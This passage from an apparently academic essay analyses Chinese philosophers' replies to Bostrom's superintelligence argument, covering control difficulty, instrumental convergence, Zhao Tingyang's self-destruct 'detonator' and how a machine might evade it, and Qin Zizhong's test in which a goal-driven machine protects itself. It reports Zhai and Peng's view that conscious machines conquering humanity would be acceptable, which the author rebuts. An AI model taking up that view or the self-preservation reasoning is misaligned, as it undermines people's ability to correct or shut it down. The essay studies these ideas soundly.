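Xu hypothesises that films help spread the fear of AI. Films need vivid characters, and science fiction is supposed to teach some science, but the science of AI is mostly mathematics, which a camera cannot show and audiences would not sit through. Film-makers therefore turn the machine into a character. Viewers readily attribute a mind to anything that looks a little like a person, and Xu supports this point by citing Epley and colleagues' study of lonely people who humanise objects.

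Xu listed three resulting mistakes. The first is that AI normally has a human body. Xu's counterexample is Unimate, the first fully automatic industrial robot, which was little more than an arm on a General Motors assembly line. The second is that AI could see everything from above and so oppress people, as the Red Queen does in *Resident Evil*. The third is that machines can easily talk and sympathise with people, like the operating system in *Her*. Xu wrote in August 2022 that existing technology could hardly produce software that converses so freely. ChatGPT appeared three months later, so this example is badly out of date, but the point that a program can recognise joy without feeling it still holds.

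The second mistake comes closest to Bostrom's subject. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI calculates that some people must die for humanity as a whole to flourish. Xu replied that computing power is not knowledge. He argued that a machine would need a complete framework for every kind of problem, which people cannot provide because they do not even agree on how to resolve the trolley problem. Xu also found VIKI's reasoning crude because, in his reconstruction, it divides the world's resources by the number of consumers and ignores that people also produce things, that ageing populations shrink, and that humanity consists of nations and families with competing interests.

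These criticisms of VIKI's economics are reasonable, but they do not show that VIKI would be harmless. A powerful machine that reasons badly about people could do as much damage as one that reasons well. The lack of agreement on ethics is also a reason to expect trouble, since programmers cannot easily give a machine the right values if nobody can say what those values are. Xu's example therefore supports the fifth Western premise, that control is difficult, even though he concludes that people need not worry.

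Xu saw the influence of films outside the cinema. Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia, modelled on Audrey Hepburn, a citizen in 2017, although it could hold only limited conversations. DeepMind's live broadcast of AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie showed Ke's face, which let viewers imagine that he was playing a person. Xu also compared the autonomous weapons imagined by supporters of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the drones in the film *Oblivion*. In reality, Xu argued, people would still choose where such a weapon flies and what it may attack. He could not imagine any organisation wanting a weapon entirely outside human control. But the Western argument is about people losing control by mistake, which could happen even if no organisation wanted it.

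Xu's hypothesis and the spread of Bostrom's book are competing explanations of how the fear reached China. People who learned the fear from films would probably describe conscious, hostile machines and mention a film or two, while readers of Bostrom would be more likely to discuss goals, resources and the speed of self-improvement. Two newspaper articles fit Xu's hypothesis better, and neither needs Bostrom as a source. Liu Liyuan's article of April 2015 took its worst danger from *The Terminator*. China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (March 2016) traced the fear that AI might enslave people to science fiction films and called it unnecessary for the time being.

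The philosophers fit the hypothesis less well, because Zhai and Peng worked from Bostrom's book and Yuan quoted Kurzweil, Hawking, Harari and Zhao. A film may still have shaped what they expected to find in those authors, which would explain why Yuan attributed a belief in machine persons to Hawking. But this is speculation, and Xu presents no survey or audience data that could test it. Epley's paper shows that people humanise objects, but it does not show that Chinese filmgoers fear superintelligence.

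*I, Robot* also complicates the test, because VIKI does harm while protecting humanity. A Chinese essay about a machine that misinterprets a benevolent goal could therefore have taken the idea from Bostrom or from the film, both of which are Western sources. Apart from one Japanese film, nearly all of Xu's examples of AI on screen come from Hollywood.

Luciano Floridi's 2016 article also names *Metropolis* and *Her*. Xu does not cite it here, and the overlap is weak evidence that he drew on it, since any critic of robot films might choose those two. He also gives the English title of *Her* as *She*, a mistake he would have been less likely to make with Floridi's article in front of him.

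### Who owns the machines

Yuan, who denied that AI could rule people, traced its real dangers to the mode of production, above all to who owns the means of production and for what purpose. Under capitalism, he argued, AI puts workers out of their jobs and widens the gap between rich and poor. The rich might combine it with genetic engineering to become superhuman, leaving most people in what Yuan, like Harari, calls a "useless class". Under socialism, the same machines would give everyone more free time. Yuan accepted that socialist countries could also misuse AI, for instance in crimes between individuals, but he thought these risks could be controlled and did not threaten human survival.

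Yuan did not rule out extinction. He claimed that rivalry between capitalist states could lead to wars fought with intelligent weapons, possibly combined with nuclear ones, and that this was the real reason for Hawking's fear. This is changed reuse, because Yuan names Hawking and keeps his conclusion but changes the cause from a machine that people cannot control to people who use machines against each other.

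Hawking distinguished these two dangers in the passage that Zhai and Peng quote in English. He says that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Yuan's theory concerns the first question, who controls AI. Public ownership might remove the motive to exploit workers, but a state-owned laboratory can still give an AI the wrong goal.

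Zhai and Peng gave a similar answer without drawing on Marxism. They reported the view that "accelerating returns" in AI may outrun existing ethics, and discussed Stuart Russell's proposal to turn human values into code. They replied that these concerns are essentially the same as older ones about technology, such as how to stop a few people from secretly using it to damage the freedom and dignity of others. They wanted open development, so that power and capital could not monopolise the technology, and a larger role for philosophers and artists. This is sensible advice, but openness alone does not answer Russell's question of how to make a machine do what people want.

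### Conscious machines as descendants

Zhai and Peng's most original argument concerns machines that are really conscious. They believed that ordinary computing could not make a machine conscious, but that a machine based on quantum mechanics might be. For them, the arrival of such a machine would be the true singularity and the true "intelligence explosion". Their term for the latter, 智能大爆发, differs from those in the Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter. They thus gave two Western terms new meanings. Good and Bostrom use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid increase in ability, while Zhai and Peng use it to mean the moment when a machine becomes a person.

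Such a machine would no longer be a tool, and it would deserve the same rights and respect as a human being. Zhai and Peng then considered the obvious objection that it might destroy humanity. They replied in three steps:

1. People would have created new persons without designing their individual characters, which is what parents do.
2. The new persons would therefore be humanity's descendants, born by a new method of reproduction.
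3. Descendants normally replace their ancestors, so their success would be a step in evolution and not a disaster.

Zhai and Peng added that even if these descendants rebelled and conquered the older humans, this would resemble past conquests of one group of people by another, not the end of humanity. They thought that those who feel otherwise mistake a personal sentiment for a valid value judgement.

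The argument has a Western precedent in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described future robots as humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book of that title. Zhai and Peng quote Moravec in a note, but on an unrelated subject, exaggerated promises to military funders, so the resemblance counts as an uncited match. They could easily have reached the idea from their own premise that a conscious machine is a person.

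The weakest step is the comparison with conquest. Conquered peoples usually saw their defeat as a disaster, and parents do not normally consent to being killed by their children. The argument also holds only if the machines are conscious. If an unconscious machine replaced humanity to make paperclips, nobody would be left to count as a descendant, and by Zhai and Peng's own standard nothing of value would have taken humanity's place.

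### Does denying consciousness answer Bostrom?

The table compares the three replies with the six Western premises. Zhai and Peng's replies come from their conclusion.

| Premise | Zhai and Peng | Xu | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating progress | Raises no essentially new ethical problem | AlphaGo is a poor basis for general AI | Past forecasts of rapid progress failed |
| Intelligence explosion | Redefined as the arrival of a conscious person | AI cannot exceed the limits of human knowledge | Learning stays within the algorithm |
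| Orthogonality | No direct reply | People do not agree on one set of values | Machines have no purposes |
| Instrumental convergence | No direct reply | No direct reply | Machines have no needs |
| Difficulty of control | Failures would resemble those of dams | People choose the targets | The main question is who owns the machine |
| Possible extinction | Conquest by descendants is not the end | The conflicts would be between human groups | Possible through war under capitalism |

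Yuan comes closest to answering orthogonality and instrumental convergence, but he uses "purpose" and "need" in a more demanding sense than Bostrom, whose machine only has to choose actions that lead to a certain result. Yuan's own description of a machine that carries out instructions without understanding them would fit the paperclip maximiser quite well.

The denial of machine consciousness works much better against opponents who consider consciousness necessary. It is a relevant reply to *The Terminator* and to Zhao's fear of a self-aware machine, but not to Bostrom, since none of the six premises mentions consciousness. The mistake, if it is one, is not peculiar to China. John Searle had already made the same objection to *Superintelligence* in *The New York Review of Books* in October 2014, arguing that computers without consciousness have no motives to act on. Yuan relied on Searle's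 older thought experiment and did not cite the review.

Other Chinese authors noticed the problem. *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"), published in Science & Technology Review in March 2016, disputed what it described as a common belief that AI is nothing to fear because it has no self and no free will. It defined the singularity as the moment when a computer can design a better computer, which is very close to Good's idea and requires no inner life. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues (2021) listed three sources of danger from strong AI. Only one was autonomous consciousness. The other two were models that nobody can explain, and unreliable algorithms and hardware.

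Yampolskiy's bilingual slides divide the routes to dangerous AI into deliberate misuse, poor design, outside influences and runaway self-improvement. Yuan's account of capitalism covers deliberate misuse but not poor design, such as a bug or a wrongly specified goal. A writer can also share Yuan's low opinion of AI and still fear it. Xie (2025) treats AI as merely a small part of automation technology, yet titles the work *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*.

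Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), philosophers at Xiamen University, denied that machines' lack of consciousness is a permanent limit in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a homo-intelligence society to a hetero-intelligence society"). They relied on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. If functionalism is true, a suitably organised computer could be conscious, and the sceptics' reassurance would no longer hold once someone built one.

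### How the sceptics could reply

The sceptics have so far mostly argued that machines have no hostile motives because they lack consciousness. They could defend their position by arguing instead that this lack limits what machines can do. AlphaGo has a goal only because people have defined what counts as winning at Go. To pursue a goal in the open world, a machine must recognise the same goal in unfamiliar situations and understand what people are trying to do. If that requires intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about the world, a machine without it could never become a superintelligence, and Bostrom's argument would fail whatever motives machines might have.

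Their work already contains some of this defence. Xu stressed that AlphaGo could not move to a new field without reprogramming. Fudan University's page *Yingjin Xu* also lists a 2018 paper, "Why is the Husserlian Notion of 'Intentionality' Needed by Artificial General Intelligence?", whose title implies that artificial general intelligence requires intentionality. Western sceptics could support the conclusion too. In a Project Syndicate article, Boden (2017), the philosopher whose anthology Yuan used, denied that artificial general intelligence was in the foreseeable future.

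This version answers Bostrom directly, but it implies a prediction that AI systems could prove false. If intentionality is necessary for general ability, systems without it should keep failing outside narrow fields. Since 2022 AI systems have learned to converse freely, and one has written a university textbook, so they are already well past the limit Xu and Yuan set. The sceptics could say that these systems have acquired some intentionality, but then they could no longer call them mere tools. If they say instead that the systems manage without it, its absence no longer shows that a superintelligence is impossible.

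## Zhao Tingyang: danger from a machine that is aware of itself

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, agrees with the sceptics that a machine without self-consciousness is only a tool. But he is a pessimist, because he thinks that scientists might one day build a self-conscious machine and that nobody could control it.

Zhao developed this view in four texts. The first, a 2018 essay, separates near worries about AI from distant ones. Jeffrey Ding's *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of a newsletter of translations, lists four near worries: a paradox about self-driving cars that Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. The distant worry is superintelligence. *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao, 2019) examines self-consciousness, the condition on which that worry depends. This eight-page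 paper is listed first on the most-cited page of the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, which published it. Zhao then published an English chapter in a Berggruen Institute collection (2021) and a 155-page book, 《人工智能的神话或悲歌》 (2022), which Zhou reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

### The names in Zhao's texts

| Text | Western thinkers named | Where the names come from | Western writers on superintelligence |
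|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 2018 | Marx | Ding's summary | None in the summary; footnotes unchecked |
| Paper, 2019 | Turing and Gödel | Abstract and keywords | None there; footnotes unchecked |
| English chapter, 2021 | More than a dozen, including Descartes, Kant, Marx, Turing, Gödel and Asimov | The chapter itself | None |
| Book, 2022 | Turing | Zhou's review | None in the review; footnotes unchecked |

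The 2021 chapter is the best evidence. In it, Zhao names Western thinkers from Plato to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, but not Bostrom, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky or Good. He may still have read them. Bostrom's book had been on sale in Chinese since 2015, and Zhao uses the word "singularity", which came from Vinge and Kurzweil. The unchecked footnotes could also contain a reference showing that he had read them.

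The chapter's pi example is weak evidence that Zhao borrowed from Bostrom. Zhao wrote that a computer asked for the last digit of pi would go on calculating forever, whereas a person would soon drop the question. Bostrom's examples of pointless goals include a machine that calculates decimals of pi. But pi is the standard example of an endless decimal, and in a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* Spock keeps a possessed computer busy with exactly this request. Zhao and Bostrom also draw opposite lessons. Zhao treats the machine's inability to stop as a sign of its limits, while Bostrom considers such a machine dangerous if it is also clever, because it will try to acquire more and more material to calculate with.

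### The argument

Zhao's case has five steps.

1. Ability alone does not make a machine dangerous.
2. A Turing machine, meaning a machine that follows fixed rules, cannot reflect on those rules.
3. A machine with a universal language of its own could reflect on its rules and rewrite them.
4. Such a machine would be a higher kind of being, and human control over it would end.
5. It would be more dangerous still if it had learned human desires, emotions and values.

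Zhao disagreed with Bostrom at the first step. He argued that every machine surpasses people at the job it does, so a machine that plays better Go or makes better diagnoses is nothing new. Even a robot that could do many different jobs would only be a new source of labour. He thought people could control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it became.

He offered little support for this last claim, and the other technology he discussed in the chapter counts against it. Zhao feared gene editing as much as AI, because changing the design of life might produce disastrous, unforeseen mutations. A mutated virus has no self-awareness, yet people can lose control of it, and it can even become resistant to the drugs meant to stop it. Zhao would need to explain why a machine that can plan, unlike a virus, should be easier to contain.

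Zhao and Bostrom define superintelligence differently, which obscures part of their disagreement. According to Zhou, the book defines super AI as AI that is more capable than general AI and is also self-conscious. Bostrom's definition requires only the greater capability. He would therefore count an unconscious machine that outwits everyone on Earth as a superintelligence, while Zhao would consider it a tool.

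### What Gödel proved

Zhao supported the second step with an analogy from logic. A mathematical system can produce its theorems one after another, he wrote, but will never produce a statement about itself unless somebody forces it to, as Kurt Gödel did in 1931. In the same way, a Turing machine will not start to reflect on itself, however fast it becomes, unless scientists build that ability into it.

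Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. Let F be such a system, free of contradictions and strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

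Here ⌜G⌝ is the number of G, and Prov(x) means that F contains a proof of the formula numbered x. So G is true exactly if F cannot prove it. If F is free of contradictions, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

This result fits Zhao's analogy badly. G is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic in the language of F, and it can be constructed mechanically, so a computer that has the axioms can write it out. The usual axioms of arithmetic even prove the statement "if these axioms are free of contradictions, then G". A computer that printed all the theorems of arithmetic in turn would eventually print this statement without any instruction to reflect.

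Computers can also read and change their own programs. The universal machine that Turing described in 1936 takes a description of a machine as its input, and that machine can be itself. Its built-in rules never change, but they let it run any program, including one that rewrites itself. Fixed rules at the lowest level therefore do not prevent change at a higher one. Similarly, a person's nerve cells presumably follow the same laws of chemistry before and after the person abandons a lifelong belief.

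Zhao could reasonably reply that the computer doesn't know that the sentence it prints is about itself, but this reply gives up the analogy. If formal self-reference is enough for reflection, machines have been capable of reflection for decades. If reflection also requires understanding, Gödel's theorem does not help, because it is not about understanding.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that no machine could be equivalent to a human mind. Zhao's claim is more modest, since he allows that scientists might one day build a reflective machine. He calls it a "super-Turing machine", meaning that, unlike ordinary machines, it is aware of itself. The term is confusing because computer scientists use "super-Turing" for hypothetical devices that compute what no Turing machine can.

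Zhao's second argument for this step comes from biology. Viruses, fish and mammals have become almost perfect at what they do, he wrote, without turning into a higher kind of being. But one line of mammals did become self-aware, through a long series of small functional changes that nobody designed, which is the kind of accident Zhao considered unlikely in machines. This matters for policy because banning the design of self-aware machines would be enough only if self-awareness cannot arise by accident. Otherwise, a laboratory could obey the ban and still produce it.

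### Can machines create?

Zhao also held that AI as it stood in 2021 was not creative because it could not invent new rules. He argued that people revise their rules when they meet a problem the rules cannot solve, while a machine stays inside its program. His test cases were paradoxes and infinity. He thought a machine would analyse "This sentence is a lie" without end, whereas people have learned to put such questions aside. But a time limit would stop the machine, and present-day chatbots will immediately explain that pi has no last digit. Zhao had made an exception for machines that are given the right answers in advance by people, and he could say that the chatbots' training did this.

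Mathematics is a harder case for Zhao. He expected AI to deal one day with Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, but he counted this as computation because people had already contributed the thinking. That is fair for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis when Zhao wrote. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The month before, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz saw a completely new construction in that proof.

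Zhao could narrow the claim by saying that a new construction within mathematics is not a new rule for mathematics, but by that standard very few mathematicians have ever been creative. The narrower claim would also be less reassuring, because Zhao concluded from the machines' lack of creativity that people were safe for the time being. Either creative machines are already self-aware, which Zhao would hardly accept, or creativity does not require self-awareness. If it does not, a machine could surprise its makers without meeting his condition for danger.

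### Language and the existential upgrade

For the third step Zhao turned to language. People can use a natural language to discuss the language itself, as they do in dictionaries and grammars, and he took this to be the source of self-reflection. Qin Zizhong (2022), in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), quotes the two functions of consciousness from Zhao's 2019 paper. Consciousness can express everything, so anything can become an object of thought. It can also express itself, so thinkers can examine the rules and limits of their own thinking. A machine with an all-purpose language of its own, equal to a human one, would have both functions and could then redefine every program it runs on.

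This account of self-consciousness is functional, since neither function in Qin's quotation requires the machine to feel anything. To that extent Zhao's condition adds no premise to the Western argument, because the ability to inspect and rewrite oneself is already part of the intelligence explosion. Zhao leaves out Good's chain of ever better machines. His machine crosses a threshold once, and he does not discuss its speed afterwards.

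In the chapter, however, he also gives the self-aware machine free will, needs and interests of its own. None of these follows from being able to describe one's own rules. A program could in principle inspect its code thoroughly, find a mistake and correct it to serve a goal that people had given it.

Zhao calls the change from tool to self-aware being an "existential upgrade", in contrast to a technological upgrade, which only improves what a thing can do. For him, this change in kind is the singularity. In 2016, Zhai and Peng had already used "singularity" for the arrival of a conscious machine, though they welcomed it. In July 2017, Yu Hai had also made consciousness a condition of the danger. According to Wenhui Bao, Yu then asked whether people might one day install a "heart" in a machine. Yu could not predict whether this was technically possible, but trusted future generations not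 to let their own creation end them. Zhao also expected humans to bring about the upgrade, but he did not share Yu's trust in future generations.

The condition also appears outside China. The references in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) include a 2017 article by R. K. Logan whose title calls consciousness "an essential condition for the singularity". Zhao may well have arrived at it independently, but he was not the first to publish it in Chinese or English. The condition is still current among Chinese computer scientists. In *认知相对论* ("Theory of cognitive relativity"), Li Yujian (2024) argues that people misunderstand strong AI when they define it by the power of its functions and not by consciousness.

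Western writers usually attribute the decision to build such a machine to competition or carelessness, but Zhao explains it through a history of ideas. In his account, medieval scholars studied all of creation in order to understand God, and ended up most interested in human beings. Later philosophers made the human subject independent of God, and modern people came to believe that they could define themselves as they liked. Zhao sees AI and gene editing as the latest stage of this project. He compares it with the creation story, in which God could safely give people free will because God remained infinitely more powerful than they were. People who create a self-aware machine would be giving free will to something stronger than themselves.

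In Zhao's view, even a kind machine would rule humans, who would survive but lose the standing that comes from deciding their own existence. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks 2019) quotes a similar warning from Turing in 1951, that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Zhao names Turing repeatedly, but for his machine and his test, so this is an uncited match, and the idea is simple enough that Zhao could have reached it independently.

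### Teaching a machine human values

Zhao considered it a mistake to make AI more human because, in the words of the 2019 paper's abstract, "all hostilities are based upon human desires and values". In the chapter he raises three objections to installing a moral code. People disagree about values, so a machine that adopted one set would oppose everyone who held another. A machine with values and emotions would also add to human conflicts. And if a code served people at a self-aware machine's expense, the machine would delete it as if it were a virus.

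Zhao's third objection contradicts Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a machine would protect its final goals, so one that really had human welfare as its final goal would keep it. For him, the difficulty is giving the machine that goal in the first place. Zhao assumes that the machine has an interest in its own freedom that is more basic than its moral code, but he does not explain where this interest comes from.

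The gap becomes a problem when he goes on to hope that a super AI, if one does appear, will have no desires, emotions or values, like the mind in Zhuangzi's phrase "I have lost myself" (吾丧我). His other example is the Monkey King in *Journey to the West*, whom the gods still feared when he was trapped under a mountain and who became harmless only when he attained Buddhahood. But a mind with no preferences could not put its own interests first. It would not want freedom, and it would have no reason to delete its moral code or do anything else.

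Bostrom's machine fits neither description. Like Zhao's enlightened mind, it feels no hatred or greed, but it has a goal and people are in the way of it. Zhao came close to this idea when he wrote that an AI with preferences would have prejudices, and would want power in order to act on them. If "preferences" include the goal of making paperclips, this is a short version of instrumental convergence. But he makes the remark while discussing human desires, so he was more likely thinking of partisanship and ambition.

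### The six premises

| Western premise | Zhao's position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating progress | Progress is accelerating, but this alone will not produce the singularity | Uncited match, with the usual inference rejected |
| Intelligence explosion | A self-aware machine rewrites its own rules; no repeated improvement | Partial uncited match |
| Orthogonality | A mind without desires or values would be harmless | No match; close to the opposite |
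| Instrumental convergence | A machine with preferences wants power, and it may compete with people for energy | Partial uncited match |
| Difficulty of control | The machine would delete a moral code, and no safety program is foolproof | Uncited match |
| Possible extinction | A self-aware machine could end humanity or merely rule it | Uncited match, with a different cause |

Zhao agrees most closely with Bostrom at the end of the argument, accepting that a superhuman machine could escape control and that humanity might not survive it. But these are the oldest and most widespread ideas on the list. The two premises for which Bostrom is best known are missing from Zhao's argument or only partly present.

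Zhao also thought that people might destroy themselves first. He expected a privileged class to keep life extension and enhanced intelligence for itself, since power and status lose their value when everyone has them. People tolerate differences of quantity, such as unequal incomes, but might not tolerate a difference in the quality of life itself, and the majority could prefer mutual destruction. Hugo de Garis had also predicted a war between people, but over whether to build the machines rather than who benefits from them.

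### Energy, a detonator and a world authority

Zhao's remedies hardly changed between 2018 and 2022. Ding reports three from the essay, and all three reappear in the 2021 chapter.

Abundant energy, which very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion might provide, is meant to prevent people and machines from competing for it. This would help with a machine whose needs are limited, but not with Bostrom's paperclip maker, which can use any amount of energy. Zhao's remark about power and status suggests that a self-aware machine might also want things that cannot be shared.

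The second remedy is a self-destruct program that goes off if the machine tries to change its own programming or remove the device. Zhao calls it a "Gödelian Program Detonator". He reasoned that Gödel had found a gap in every system that the system cannot close, so the machine could never disarm the device. But Gödel's result applies only to consistent systems with enough arithmetic, and some simpler systems, such as the arithmetic of addition alone, have no such gap. More importantly, the result limits what a system can prove, and a machine can erase code without proving anything about it. The machine could also build a second machine without the device.

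Zhao called the detonator a philosophical fancy and criticised it himself. A machine able to reflect might crack the program in an unforeseen way, or go mad and deliberately destroy itself when people could no longer live without it. He concluded that only a ban on all-purpose AI capable of self-reflection would be completely safe. This position is much more radical than the detonator suggests, and closer to Yudkowsky's call to stop development than to most of Bostrom's proposals for control.

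A ban needs someone to enforce it. Zhao's third remedy is a world authority on the model of tianxia (天下, "all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese term for the whole world as a single political order. He argued that each country and company acts reasonably when it pursues its own advantage, and that the sum of these reasonable choices can be a disaster for everyone. No existing political system, democracy included, has solved this problem. His proposal has three principles:

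- *Global internalisation*: the world becomes one political unit, so no country remains outside it as a rival.
- *Relational rationality*: reducing the harm that people do to each other comes before increasing what each of them gains.
- *Confucian improvement*: a change counts as an improvement only if everyone becomes better off.

Economists normally use a weaker test than Confucian improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If a few rich people doubled their lifespans and nothing else changed, that would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one. Zhao's principle thus rules out the privileged class he feared.

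The tianxia proposal is the part of Zhao's case that is most clearly independent of Western writing on AI. In *A Political Philosophy of World*, Zhao (2008) complained that the globe remains in a Hobbesian chaos because it lacks a political institution that everyone accepts. When he turned to AI ten years later, he proposed the same remedy. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2018, the year of Zhao's first essay on AI. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world considers how to stabilise a civilisation that its own inventions might destroy, and its Chinese translator sums up the answer as better preventive policing and global governance. Here the two seem to have approached the same problem independently, since Zhao's theory is much older than his interest in AI.

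Zhao's proposal is original, but that does not make it practical. Countries would have to cooperate to create the authority, and their failure to cooperate is the reason for wanting one. Zhao admitted that humanity does not yet have the kind of politics he has in mind. The sort of ruling group he warned about would also have a strong reason to seek control of an authority that could stop any laboratory in the world. *柏林论辩* ("Berlin debates") records a discussion of his tianxia theory at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019, where philosophers pressed him on equality, democracy and human rights, and on the gap between what ought to be and what is.

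Zhao justified the ban with a Chinese classic, the *Book of Changes*. He drew on its idea of 生生 (shēngshēng), the continued flourishing of life, to argue that people should not develop any technology capable of destroying the species. He supported this rule with the history of the character 作 (zuò), "to make". Most scholars think its oldest form shows the making of a shirt collar, but Zhao preferred to see a foot pressing down on a plough. On his reading, "making" originally meant securing the next harvest. Yu Hai had also used the *Book of Changes* to defend human survival in 2017. Both writers used the classic to support the value of survival, but took their accounts of how a machine could threaten it from other sources, in Zhao's case mainly Turing and Gödel.

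### The Bostrom of China?

Ding made the comparison only in the newsletter's title, with a question mark, and did not argue for it. He was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, so Bostrom was the obvious comparison. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. A professor of political philosophy told him Zhao was very influential in China.

The comparison has some merit as a description of Zhao's role. Both men are philosophers who treated superintelligence as a serious threat to human existence when many of their colleagues did not, and others have built on their work. Both also ended up thinking about world government.

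The title misrepresents his arguments. Bostrom thinks a capable machine with the wrong goal is dangerous even if it is not self-aware, while Zhao thinks a machine without self-awareness is safe however capable it is. By Zhao's test, some of the machines Bostrom considers most dangerous would count as tools, and most of Bostrom's book would be about a danger that does not exist. A reader who took the title literally might also assume that Zhao had brought Bostrom's ideas to China, which the known evidence does not support.

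### Qin Zizhong's test for self-consciousness

Zhao's account soon had Chinese successors. In October 2019, Jiang Yi argued in the journal that had published Zhao's paper that the debate about AI and self-consciousness must first separate intelligence from consciousness, though it is unclear whether Jiang was answering Zhao. Yuan Wei quoted Zhao as an opponent in 2021, and Yang Qingfeng later wrote of an "existential upgrade" (存在的升级). The best-documented successor is Qin Zizhong, who teaches at Hainan University's School of Marxism.

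Qin broadly accepted Zhao's account of self-consciousness but thought it incomplete, because it explained what self-consciousness is without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin also relaxed the condition about language, so that a machine needs to express only enough things, not everything. Qin thought that computer languages already allow this, but that machines lacked reflection.

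Qin expected reflection to develop from what the article calls unsupervised learning, in which programmers fix some of a machine's goals and let it revise others. The term normally means finding patterns in unlabelled data, which does not involve goals. Suppose a robot can choose between a route on which it has a 50 per cent chance of losing an arm and a safe one. Qin argued that if the robot learns by itself to take the safe route, it behaves much as a self-conscious person would.

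The test quantifies this idea using an imaginary robot forest ranger called Azhi (阿智), which makes two choices in a row. Each action has a goal value from 0 to 10 for what it achieves and a self-value from −10 to 0 for the damage to Azhi. The next table adds up Qin's figures for each route.

| Route | Goal value | Self-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (the program is ruined) | 10 | −10 | 0 |
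| Action 2, then its follow-up | 6 + 5 = 11 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 10 |
| Action 3, then its follow-up | 5 + 8 = 13 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 |
| Action 4, then its follow-up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Azhi always chooses the first action, it pursues the goal without regard for itself, and Qin concludes that it is not self-conscious. The second and third actions have the same total, but the third damages the hardware. If Azhi has learned to prefer the second without being instructed to, Qin considers it aware of its own value, at least functionally.

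Qin's own figures allow another explanation. A machine that pursued only the goal and gave its own survival no weight would also avoid the first action, because a ruined program earns 10 and then nothing more, while the third route earns 13. It would accept the damaged hardware only because the task ends there. If there were a third stage, and intact hardware let it earn more than two extra points, the second route, which earns 11, would overtake the third. The machine would then protect its hardware too and pass the test, even though it still gave its own survival no weight.

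This is Bostrom's reason for expecting almost any capable machine to preserve itself. Qin's test therefore cannot distinguish a machine that values itself from one that stays intact to carry out its task. The difference matters a great deal for Zhao's theory, which counts the second machine as a harmless tool, though it may matter little for safety, since both machines would resist being switched off.

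Qin was more hopeful than Zhao and drew the opposite conclusion from Gödel. Qin argued that evolution has made people more complex than any formal system. No sufficiently strong formal system can prove every truth, so Qin expected people to keep the advantage in general ability even where machines win in single fields. Gödel's theorem does not support this either, because it limits formal systems without showing that people are free of that limit. Qin called for moderate intervention in AI development, whereas Zhao wanted a ban.

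The notes to Qin's article cite 21 different works. Nine are by Chinese authors, including Zhao, Xu Yingjin and Qin. The other 12 are foreign books in Chinese translation, including one by Kurzweil and two by Harari but none by Bostrom. Qin traced the fear that a self-conscious AI might end humanity mainly to science fiction and normative research, and named Hawking and Zhao as the people who had discussed it. By 2022, then, a Chinese philosopher could take up the subject from another Chinese philosopher and write an article on it without citing *Superintelligence*.

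## Humanist and classical answers: Han Shuifa, He Huaihong and the Berggruen volume

Three years before Qin Zizhong's article, Han Shuifa, a professor of philosophy at Peking University, directly cited Western warnings from Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Max Tegmark in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the era of artificial intelligence"). Han (2019) accepted that machines might one day outthink people but still argued for optimism.

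Han warns in the opening paragraph that a further upgrade of AI might produce a superintelligence that surpasses people in intellect and could rule, enslave or even destroy them. Han gives no source for this, and the wording is too general to identify one, but the footnotes are more informative.

### Twenty-six footnotes

Han's article has 26 notes, three of which only explain a term or a technology. The other 23 cite 18 works, 16 of them Western. The table lists them in order of first appearance.

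| Work | Edition | Notes | Citation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Webster, *Theories of the Information Society* | English, 2014 | 1 | Background |
| Wolfgang Ertel, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* | English, 2017 | 1 | Definition of AI, which Han finds too thin |
| Yampolskiy, *Artificial Superintelligence* | English, 2016 | 2 | Background, then target |
| Kant, lectures on logic | Chinese, 1991 | 1 | Support |
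| *Book of Changes* | Chinese, 1998 | 1 | Support |
| George Sarton on science and humanism | Chinese, 1989 | 1 | Background |
| Sartre, *Existentialism Is a Humanism* | Chinese, 1988 | 1 | Target |
| Alan Bullock, *The Humanist Tradition in the West* | Chinese, 1997 | 1 | Background |
| Hans Jonas on technology, medicine and ethics | Chinese, 2008 | 3 | Target |
| Jürgen Habermas, *The Future of Human Nature* | English, 2003 | 1 | Target |
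| Ronald Dworkin, *Sovereign Virtue* | English, 2000 | 1 | Support |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | English, 2017 | 2 | Support |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | English, 2014 | 2 | Support, then target |
| Pu Muming and colleagues on brain research | Chinese, 2016 | 1 | Support |
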